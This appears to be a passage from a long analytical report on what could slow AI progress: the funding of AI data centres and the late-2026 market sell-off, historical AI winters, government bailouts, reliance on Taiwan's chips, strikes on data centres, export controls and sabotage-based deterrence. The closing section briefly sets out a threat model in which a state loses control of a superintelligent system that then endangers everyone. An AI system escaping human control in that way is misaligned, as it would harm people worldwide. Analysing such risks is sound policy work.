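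The big companies have also committed to spend far more than they have borrowed. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimates that five of them had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026 and another $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which do not count as debt (Key4biz, *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*). Those commitments include about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet started. They make the companies riskier to lend to, but they also slow any fall in spending, because a company has to pay for a lease it has signed even if its shares have crashed.

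Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to pay for their chips, so they rely heavily on selling shares. They do not have to repay this money or pay interest on it, but they can raise enough only while investors expect rapid growth.

Suppliers also fund their own customers. A cloud company or chipmaker buys a stake in an AI developer. The investment helps the developer borrow more, and the developer promises to spend heavily on the supplier's chips or services. The promised sales help raise the supplier's share price, which makes the next deal easier to afford. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a post for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describe 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of investment in shares, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future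 purchases. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* warns against adding these numbers together, because they represent different kinds of financial exposure.

Chipmakers also guarantee other companies' loans. Horowitz puts Nvidia's maximum exposure to such guarantees at $118 billion. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described a possible guarantee twice that size for a single project.

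Supplier finance is the source of funding most likely to fail suddenly. If a developer runs short of money and cancels its orders, the supplier loses the sales and part of the value of its stake in the developer, and may also have to repay the developer's loans. The supplier then has less to invest in other developers, just when their lenders are becoming nervous.

### The autumn of 2026

All of these sources came under pressure at once in October and November 2026. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell 13% after it reported weak search revenue and a second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 3.5% the next day and ended October down 6.7%. Head Topics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* attributes November's losses to worries about circular financing, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and the Democrats' gains in the midterm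 elections, as well as doubts about whether AI would ever earn enough. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left on 12 November and returned on 23 November.

At its lowest, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was more than 11% below its early-October record, and Nvidia's share price had almost halved. Even after a strong rally on 23 November, American shares were worth $5 trillion less than at their peak (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*, 2026). By 1 December the S&P 500 was within 5.3% of its record, but Nvidia was still 34% below its own (The Korea Times, *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*, 2026).

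Anthropic went public during this period. Most of the share prices below come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* and The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

| Date | Price of one Anthropic share |
|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00, the offer price |
| 19 November, first day of trading | $111.50 at the opening, $115.10 at the highest |
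| 24 November | $81.91 at the close, the first below the offer price |
| 25 November | $73.85 at the lowest |
| 30 November | $106.45 at the close |
| 3 December | $122.18, a record |

Investors paid $93.5 billion in Anthropic's offering, more than in any previous listing. Anthropic sold all but 24 million of the 1.127 billion shares itself, so it received about $91.6 billion before fees, according to its published terms (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale at the same time took the total above $100 billion, according to the Hindustan Times. The buyers lost money when the price fell below the $83 they had paid a few days earlier, but Anthropic still had enough to build two one-gigawatt data centres. Even if it had sold the same shares at $73.85, it would have received about $81.5 billion.

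The sell-off would have mattered more to Anthropic if it had closed the market to new listings before 19 November. Companies that have yet to list still face that risk. Many have postponed their listings to 2027, and OpenAI has suggested it may list then, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*.

Spending plans barely moved while prices fell. In October the research firm TrendForce expected nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). After the third-quarter results, analysts still expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend over $1.04 trillion in 2027. In early December Moody's thought these four, Oracle and CoreWeave could together spend more than $1 trillion. Orders also held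 up. South Korea's exports reached a record $121.64 billion in November, more than double the figure a year earlier, and computer chips accounted for much of the increase.

The clearest reduction in spending was Microsoft's $5 billion cut. Construction delays at smaller cloud companies caused it, not a shortage of money, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). The clearest delay to training was at Anthropic. On 30 November, it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, saying it needed the time to reach its safety goals. Its shares rose almost 16% that day, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German guide for investors.

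This is only weak evidence that AI spending can survive a crash. The sell-off was short, and companies had ordered most of the equipment arriving in November long before it began. Data centres also take so long to build that funding lost in November 2026 might not reduce computing capacity until 2028. PYMNTS reports that in a Bank of America survey that month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase it.

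### Too little revenue, or too little capacity

Pessimists about AI investment mostly accept that the technology works, but they think it doesn't earn enough soon enough. Horowitz cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return. That averages $1.7 trillion a year if it covers the five years from 2026. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses together took in about $77 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of just over $300 billion a year, and not all of that came from AI.

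Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the boom could end much sooner than most investors expect because borrowing is becoming more expensive. He points to rising yields on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta bonds, and to CoreWeave, which had to offer 8.36% instead of 7.62% when it enlarged a $3.1 billion financing. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told the Wall Street Journal that investors used to assume "any money spent on AI was money well spent" but had begun to reconsider even before the trouble at Nvidia.

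The other common worry is that prices will fall. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are cheaper than Claude or ChatGPT, and Anthropic has warned that they could force prices down. If customers switch, a developer's revenue may stop growing even while people use more AI. Investors who value Anthropic at 40 times its sales over the past year are assuming that this won't happen. A price war would help people who use AI but hurt the companies that pay for frontier training.

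Optimists reply that demand is growing faster than companies can build. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon's rose 39%. Amazon's chief executive says its cloud capacity for 2027 is largely sold out, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies in the summer of 2026 and found that none planned to cut their AI budgets and 73% expected to raise them. Janice Quek, an analyst at CFRA Research who recommends Anthropic's shares, thinks the company can keep charging more for the best models because customers have stayed despite cheaper rivals.

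Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence for the optimists' view. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months. But quarterly growth slowed from almost 150% to 47%. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year, which is enough to pay for a lot of chips, but at 10% a quarter it would grow by less than half.

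Cloud sales are weaker evidence than they look, because AI developers are among the biggest buyers, and some of them pay with money that cloud companies and chipmakers invested in them. Revenue from ordinary businesses and consumers is a better test of whether the boom can last. Anthropic's sales suggest that this revenue is large, though still far less than Gartner's total requires.

### Recession and interest rates

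AI spending is now large enough to affect whether there is a recession. In the year to September 2026 the American economy grew 2.1%, and Jefferies attributes 1.39 percentage points of that to AI-driven capital expenditure. If the spending had stayed flat, growth might have been well below 1%, though the true effect is smaller because the US imports many of the chips, and those imports would have stopped growing too. If a few companies cut their AI spending, the economy could therefore weaken, which would reduce advertising and other revenue and lead to further cuts.

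Central banks usually respond to a recession by lowering interest rates, which would make data centres cheaper to finance. They may be slow to do so this time because the war with Iran has pushed up energy prices. On 1 December 2026 oil stood at almost $95 a barrel. Investors expected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise rates again that month, and the ten-year government bond yielded over 5%. The IMF warned in April that AI investment could slow significantly if the conflict continued. AI investment has kept growing since, so expensive oil alone does not seem to be enough to stop it.

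### Earlier collapses

AI research has lost its funding several times, in periods known as AI winters. In 1966 an American committee called ALPAC concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and government agencies largely stopped paying for research on it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers promised. He argued that methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. Britain cut AI research back to a few universities, and large-scale funding returned only in 1983, when the government feared Japanese competition.

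The AI winter of the late 1980s began in the commercial market. Companies had bought expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules, along with special computers to run them. In 1987 the market for these computers collapsed because ordinary machines had become good enough and cost much less. Many expert systems also proved expensive to keep up to date, and the American military's research agency cut its AI budget.

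Each time, funders withdrew when results were disappointing, and they often stayed away for about a decade. But useful research continued. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks, in 1986, and demonstrated an important kind of image-recognition network in 1989. They could do this because they needed little more than a salary and an ordinary computer. Frontier researchers today need large numbers of expensive chips to test their ideas, so losing funding could damage their work more. But they are less likely to lose as much of it. In 1973, a single report could end most of a country's AI funding because one or two agencies provided it. Now the money comes from many companies and investors in several countries, and from millions of paying customers.

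The dot-com crash is a closer match for the current boom. The Nasdaq Composite lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, and equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products. When those customers went bankrupt, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the sales. Investment in telecoms networks fell steeply over the following two years. Share prices fell before investment did, so the steady spending plans of November 2026 do not prove that the danger has passed.

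Internet use kept growing every year during the crash, and the unused fibre made the online video and cloud computing of the following decade much cheaper. An AI crash would leave behind less of lasting value, because AI chips become obsolete within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades. Buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer than the chips. In the first year or two, surviving developers might even get more compute for their money, because bankrupt companies would sell or rent out their chips cheaply. The shortage would come later, when those chips needed replacing and few companies had ordered new ones.

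The Great Depression was far worse than either, and it is the best test of how a severe shortage of money affects invention. US patent applications fell by roughly 40% between 1929 and 1933. But the chemical company DuPont invented nylon in 1935, and American manufacturers employed several times as many research scientists in 1940 as in the late 1920s. The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the US.

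That is only partly encouraging for AI. Companies kept their laboratories because scientists were cheap compared with factories, but they stopped building factories, and private investment in buildings and equipment fell by around three-quarters. Frontier AI depends on spending on both researchers and data centres. In a depression, developers could probably afford to keep their researchers, who would keep finding better algorithms, but few could afford to continue enlarging their data centres.

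### Whether governments would pay instead

American officials have said they would not rescue AI companies. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She quickly withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had several frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. That argument is good if a single company mismanages its money, but a general loss of confidence would affect all the developers.

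The government has been more generous than its statements suggest. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had mostly already promised. Kiplinger's *Stocks Rally, Nvidia Rises as Markets Feel for a Bottom* cites a Semafor report that Trump was seriously discussing a government stake in Nvidia in late 2026, though the White House had not yet raised the idea with the company. Horowitz says Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after pressure from Trump.

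The government can also help AI companies without giving them money. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a bill to speed up building permits is full of gifts to the AI industry and is part of a wider White House effort to protect it from economic reality. Faster permits would help companies that have money and are waiting to build, but would do little for a company that has lost its lenders.

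Other governments have set up their own programmes. In February 2025 the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centres, but expected private investors to provide much of the total. A month later China announced a state-backed fund that aims to attract 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, for AI and other advanced technologies over 20 years. The four biggest American companies spend more than that amount on data centres and equipment every quarter.

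Replacing all the private money would be very expensive. The $1 trillion that companies plan to spend in 2027 is about 3% of the American economy, roughly as much as the US spends on defence. NASA received less than 1% at the height of the Apollo programme. Vamvakidis and Wu also warn that governments are much less able to support their economies than in the past, because their debts are high and borrowing has become more expensive.

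A government that only wanted to keep the most advanced AI improving could spend much less by funding one large data centre and the training runs on it. The US could afford that even in a deep recession, especially if it bought chips and buildings from bankrupt companies. Progress would probably still slow, because the project would have fewer chips for experiments than the whole industry has now and no competitors to learn from. Loan guarantees would cost even less at first, because the government pays only if the borrower defaults.

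Any rescue of the AI industry would be unpopular. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse the industry a bailout and predicts that doing so could win them a lasting majority. Horowitz, writing from the right, compares an AI rescue to the bank bailouts of 2008 and 2009, which helped create the Tea Party movement. The president can take some steps alone, but Congress would have to approve a rescue costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and many of the new members are sceptical of data centres.

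## War, export controls and the supply of chips

Government money can replace lost private investment, but it cannot make up for a halt in chip production. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, so a war there is the conflict people most often name as a threat to AI progress. Wars elsewhere have already damaged data centres, with drones and missiles hitting sites in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine in 2026. In peacetime, governments restrict the supply of chips through export controls, which slow AI in the targeted countries much more than AI as a whole.

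### How much depends on Taiwan

TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). Although the company has a factory in Arizona, the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* estimates that Taiwan still produces about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI needs. Focus Taiwan puts TSMC's share of all sales by contract chipmakers at 72.5%, but that figure understates how much AI depends on TSMC because it includes simpler chips that many other companies can make.

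According to Epoch AI, a finished AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as well as a logic die. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, the memory feeds it data, and the packaging joins the two. The main packaging process is TSMC's CoWoS. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS capacity by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

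If production in Taiwan stopped, AI companies would face a worse shortage of advanced packaging than of advanced logic dies. They could outbid phone makers for dies from the remaining factories, which make about 10% of the world's supply, close to the 12% that AI used in 2025. The two estimates may define "advanced" differently, and AI's share has probably grown since. For packaging, there are almost no other buyers to outbid, because AI companies already buy nearly all of it.

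Most of that packaging happens in Taiwan. TSMC aims to package 125,000 wafers a month with CoWoS, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the research firm IDC. A wafer is a silicon disc that holds many chips. t.media reports that Nvidia takes more than half of the 2026 output. TSMC plans to finish two packaging plants in Arizona by 2028, according to TVBS. Until they open, AI chips made in Arizona will generally have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

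Memory production is less concentrated in Taiwan, but SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory nearby in South Korea. The American company Micron makes some of its memory in Taiwan. The newest generation of high-bandwidth memory also needs a logic die under each stack. Samsung has begun making its own dies, but SK Hynix buys them from TSMC.

### How output could stop

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) has the fullest list of ways a conflict could cut off Taiwan's chips. Allyn-Feuer is a biologist who manages AI products, and Sanders is a semiconductor specialist at OpenAI. The table groups their scenarios and adds a blockade, which Anthropic named as a risk when it prepared to sell shares. The last column is a rough judgement of how quickly American developers could get chips again.

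| What happens | Why the chips stop | How soon they could return |
|---|---|---|
| China blockades the island | Fuel, chemicals and spare parts cannot get in, and chips cannot get out | Within months of the blockade ending, if the factories are intact |
| Fighting damages the factories | Chip-making machines are delicate and need clean air, power and water | Years |
| Someone sabotages them | Taiwan, its allies or TSMC's own staff deny them to China, or China destroys them as it retreats | Years |
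| Staff flee or refuse to work | Newcomers do not know the processes well enough to make usable chips cheaply | When the staff return |
| Foreign suppliers withdraw | Machines need parts and neon gas, and makers can disable their software remotely | When the suppliers return |
| China captures the factories intact | Chips go to Chinese buyers | Perhaps never |
| Investors fear a war that has not begun | TSMC and its customers build less in Taiwan | Output continues but grows more slowly |

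A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production without any attack on the factories. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy and stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas, its main fuel for generating electricity. The war with Iran caused a much milder disruption by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the route for roughly a third of Taiwan's gas. TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were still 51% higher than a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. Taiwan could buy gas from other countries when the strait closed, but a blockade would stop those shipments too.

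Capturing TSMC's factories in Taiwan would probably do China little good, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If ASML stopped sending parts and engineers, the machines would gradually fail. Pham and Scholten (2026) suggest in *The Chain of Peace* that this dependence might deter a war. But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and a government that wanted the island for political reasons might accept losing the chips.

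Fear of war has not yet reduced investment. TSMC told investors to expect capital spending of $52–56 billion in 2026, in Taiwan as well as Arizona. Its American customers still order everything it can make in Taiwan.

### How long replacement would take

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected production to move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants, but only over several years, because other factories had no spare capacity. A chip design also has to be reworked for each manufacturer's process, and a new production line produces many defective chips at first. The AI boom has since filled the factories further, so replacing the lost production would probably be no easier now.

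TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That gap of about four and a half years agrees with Edelman and Ho's estimate of four to five years for a new leading-edge factory.

In 2026, plants outside Taiwan can make some advanced chips but could not replace Taiwan's production. TSMC's Arizona factory makes some of Nvidia's AI chips on a process two generations behind the best that TSMC sells in volume. Samsung's newest process makes a phone processor and chips for mining cryptocurrency, and Zeng reports that fewer of the chips are now defective. Intel also has an advanced process but few outside customers. t.media expects neither rival to weaken TSMC's dominance this year.

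The Trump administration aims to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic factories by the end of the president's term, in January 2029. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the US "impossible", but the American goal is a share of demand and could be met with a smaller move. TSMC is spending $265 billion on American sites and is discussing a role in Terafab, an enormous chip complex that Elon Musk plans to build in Texas. Morningstar analysts estimate that matching Terafab's full planned size would triple TSMC's effective capacity, but the companies have not reached an agreement.

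J. Travis Mosier, a former Commerce Department official quoted in AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026), expects TSMC to keep "the crown jewels in Taiwan" while Arizona's share grows. Anthropic said in its October filing with American regulators, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*, that efforts to build enough capacity outside Taiwan were still "in early stages" and might not reduce the risk of disruption much in the foreseeable future. This warning matches the construction schedules, although companies list every danger they can think of in such filings.

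### What would keep running

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry. But companies would keep using the chips they already have to train models and serve customers, and researchers would keep looking for better algorithms. The US had more than five million AI chips in February 2026, according to a rough estimate in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026).

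Suppose that training hardware normally grows 3.55-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as in the earlier calculations, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold. Now suppose that no new chips arrive for two years, after which hardware grows at its old rate again. Developers would end the halt with about a thirteenth of the hardware they would otherwise have had (3.55 × 3.55 ≈ 12.6). The delay to a capability that needs a thousand times today's effective compute would depend on how much algorithms improved in the meantime.

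| What algorithms do | Years without the halt | Years with it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop improving during the halt | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 years |
| Go on improving threefold a year | 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.1 years |
| Improve ninefold a year, with or without a halt | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 years |

The first row is too pessimistic, because researchers would still have their existing chips for experiments. But the second row may be too optimistic if progress in algorithms needs a growing supply of experiments, as the Whitfill model assumes. Under these assumptions, a delay of one to two years therefore seems most likely without a software-only acceleration.

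The assumptions about the factories matter more. If a war destroyed them and output took five years to recover, the delay would be five years in the first row and about 2.7 years in the second. The calculation also leaves out the financial crash that would probably follow an invasion, the chips that would break without being replaced, and any chips that armed forces took for their own use.

Developers could soften the effect of a wartime halt in chip production. As in a spending freeze, they could enlarge their final training runs by giving up experiments. They could also take chips away from customers, though they would lose the revenue. Engineers would keep improving chip designs during the halt, so the first chips made after it would be better than those made before the war.

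A war over Taiwan could also change which country leads in AI. American developers would lose the growth in hardware that keeps them ahead, while Chinese developers already get some of their chips from factories in mainland China. Those chips are worse and scarcer, so China would be unlikely to take the lead quickly, but the gap would probably narrow.

### Data centres under attack

On 1 March 2026, the day after the US and Israel began their war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone exploded near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

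The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting ruined more equipment. Cloud companies protect customers by dividing each region into several zones that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, which standard backup plans did not allow for.

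At the end of April, Amazon expected its damaged UAE cloud region to take several months to recover (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In Bahrain, damage to a second zone that month took the whole region offline. On 15 September, Amazon admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). By then the UAE region had lacked full service for six and a half months, and the Bahrain region had been down for about five. Amazon said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

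Amazon's customers mainly lost data and services, whereas an AI developer would mainly lose chips. It can copy a half-trained model to another country in advance, but it can continue the training there only if it has enough chips there. AI data centres are also bigger targets. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, higher than the estimate of nearly $40 billion given earlier. It also reports that OpenAI has not signed its lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi.

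Iran continues to threaten the industry. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that he accused of aiding invasions. But EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects has generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs and some delays caused by the closure of Hormuz. Oracle is opening more data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but will not disclose all their locations, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). The UAE is considering spreading the Abu Dhabi complex over several sites, and officials have discussed building underground. Both ideas would make AI infrastructure safer but more expensive.

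The war between Russia and Ukraine has reached machines that train AI models. From late September 2026, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. On 8 October, Ukrainian drones hit a site at Sasovo that housed two of the three supercomputers of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. Over the next ten days, they hit two more Yandex sites and data centres serving the bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

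Accounts of the damage conflict. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) thought smoke had probably harmed all three supercomputers, and that cleaning them would take months and replacing their chips would take years. Yandex later said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them somewhere safer, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has a reason to play down the damage, but the specialists seem to have been judging from outside the company. Yandex had not switched the machines back on by 26 October, so even if they were unharmed, the two from Sasovo had been idle for over two weeks.

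None of this delayed the most advanced AI. Yandex trains its models on Nvidia chips from 2020, and Western sanctions prevent it from buying better ones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* notes that the target at Sasovo may have been a machine-tool factory on the same site. The companies that lead in AI do most of their training in the US, far from any current war. The attacks matter more because they show any state planning to sabotage a rival's AI project that cheap drones can put a data centre out of action for months.

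### Export controls

Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them. It later closed gaps in the rules and extended them to high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced machines, so Chinese factories have to make fine patterns with older ones, which is slower and wastes more chips.

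The US has also moved to loosen some of its rules. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The controls also reach well beyond China, because the US can use access to chips to set terms for its partners. *A chip deadline and a war* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) describes a July 2026 rule that lets two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they must either have become American companies or seek approval again, and the rule does not define what becoming American involves.

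Export controls have not stopped advanced AI chips from reaching China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that Nvidia processors were still reaching Chinese buyers, allegedly through networks in Southeast Asia. Unauthorised exports of AI chips and servers to China are not currently a crime in Taiwan, but it plans to make them one.

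Chinese developers say the chip shortage is holding them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. In its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, leaving little for research.

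The measured lag is short, however. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Some of that lag would exist without the controls, because American companies started earlier and spend more. The lag would probably be longer, though, if Chinese developers could not learn from American models through distillation. The controls also took time to have an effect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which alarmed American investors in January 2025, on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules and had sold legally for about a year.

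Critics argue that the controls are self-defeating because they speed up Chinese chip-making. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company loses sales because of them, called them a failure in 2025. The controls have given Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, customers who might have preferred Nvidia. Beijing has also helped Huawei by discouraging companies from buying the American chips that the controls allow. But China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls began, so it was going to pursue self-sufficiency anyway.

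China still makes relatively few AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. The US has over five million, many of them more powerful. Export controls therefore seem likely to hold Chinese developers back for the next few years, even if the controls eventually lead China to build a stronger chip industry than it otherwise would have.

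Export controls affect AI development as a whole much less than they affect China's. TSMC sells all the AI chips it can make, so a chip that American rules keep out of China goes to a buyer elsewhere. As long as that is true, the controls mostly change who has the computing power. They could slow progress at the frontier if competition from China makes American companies hurry, or if China would otherwise have taken the lead, but no one has shown that either effect is large.

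Export controls may also affect the risk of war. If China could buy the best Taiwanese chips, it would lose that supply by invading Taiwan. Controls reduce that potential loss, and Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would reduce it further. This weakens the deterrent Pham and Scholten describe, though chips are only one of many things that China would lose in a war over Taiwan.

### How war could speed AI up

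Governments at war have often paid for technical programmes that peacetime budgets would not have covered. The US spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and had a working atomic bomb within three years of beginning full-scale work. The American army also paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of shells faster. A government that expected AI to decide a war might pay just as readily for data centres, and it could override the planning rules and local objections that delay them.

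Extra money would help AI less than it helped the Manhattan Project, because AI is already so well funded. The Manhattan Project cost less than 0.5% of US GDP even in its most expensive year, while AI companies plan to spend the equivalent of about 3% in 2027. If a war cut the supply of chips, the companies would be unable to spend much of that money.

The closest precedent for losing Taiwan's chips is probably the rubber shortage of 1942. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber, which it needed for tyres and aircraft. The government paid for dozens of factories to make synthetic rubber. American output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, enough to replace nearly all the rubber the country had imported.

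Advanced chips are harder to replace than rubber was. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and ordinary chemical companies could run the plants. A leading-edge chip factory needs staff with years of experience and machines from ASML, which delivered only 44 of its most advanced type in 2024. Working around the clock can speed up construction, and TSMC built a factory for older chips in Kumamoto, Japan, in about 20 months this way. But equipping a plant and getting its processes to work takes longer, so even generous wartime funding might save only a year or two of the usual four to five.

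War also diverts resources from technologies that armed forces do not need immediately. Britain closed its television service in September 1939 and did not reopen it until 1946. Governments at war today would want AI for intelligence, drones and cyberattacks, and might move researchers and chips from long-term research to those uses.

War is most likely to speed up AI development if it does not reach Taiwan, because governments would have a reason to spend more and chip supplies would continue. In 2026, South Korea's chip exports and TSMC's sales both rose quickly during the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, although commercial demand explains most of that growth. Fear of a war over Taiwan has a similar effect, because it gives the US a reason to subsidise factories at home. If that war never happens, the world will have more chip factories than it would have built without the fear.

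## Deterrence: the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

The states that hit data centres in 2026 were fighting wars over other things, but a state might also attack one because it feared the AI a rival was building there. Or it might threaten an attack in the hope that the rival would hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data. If they are right, the US and China's fear of each other could slow the most advanced projects without any treaty or law.

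### Why a state might attack

According to the argument, a state has two reasons to fear a rival that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could develop weapons that no one else can match, perhaps including ways to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control, the system could threaten everyone. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure other states, because they could not make a dominant state keep it.

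Both dangers are greatest in what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubted that either the US or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that even a state with AGI would not automatically dominate others, because it would still have to put the technology to valuable use at a reasonable cost. But a government that expected to be dominated might attack even if it was wrong.

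A state frightened by a rival's AI project would probably start small. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether milder measures work before it risks a war, as *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out. That paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence and wants governments to prevent it for now.

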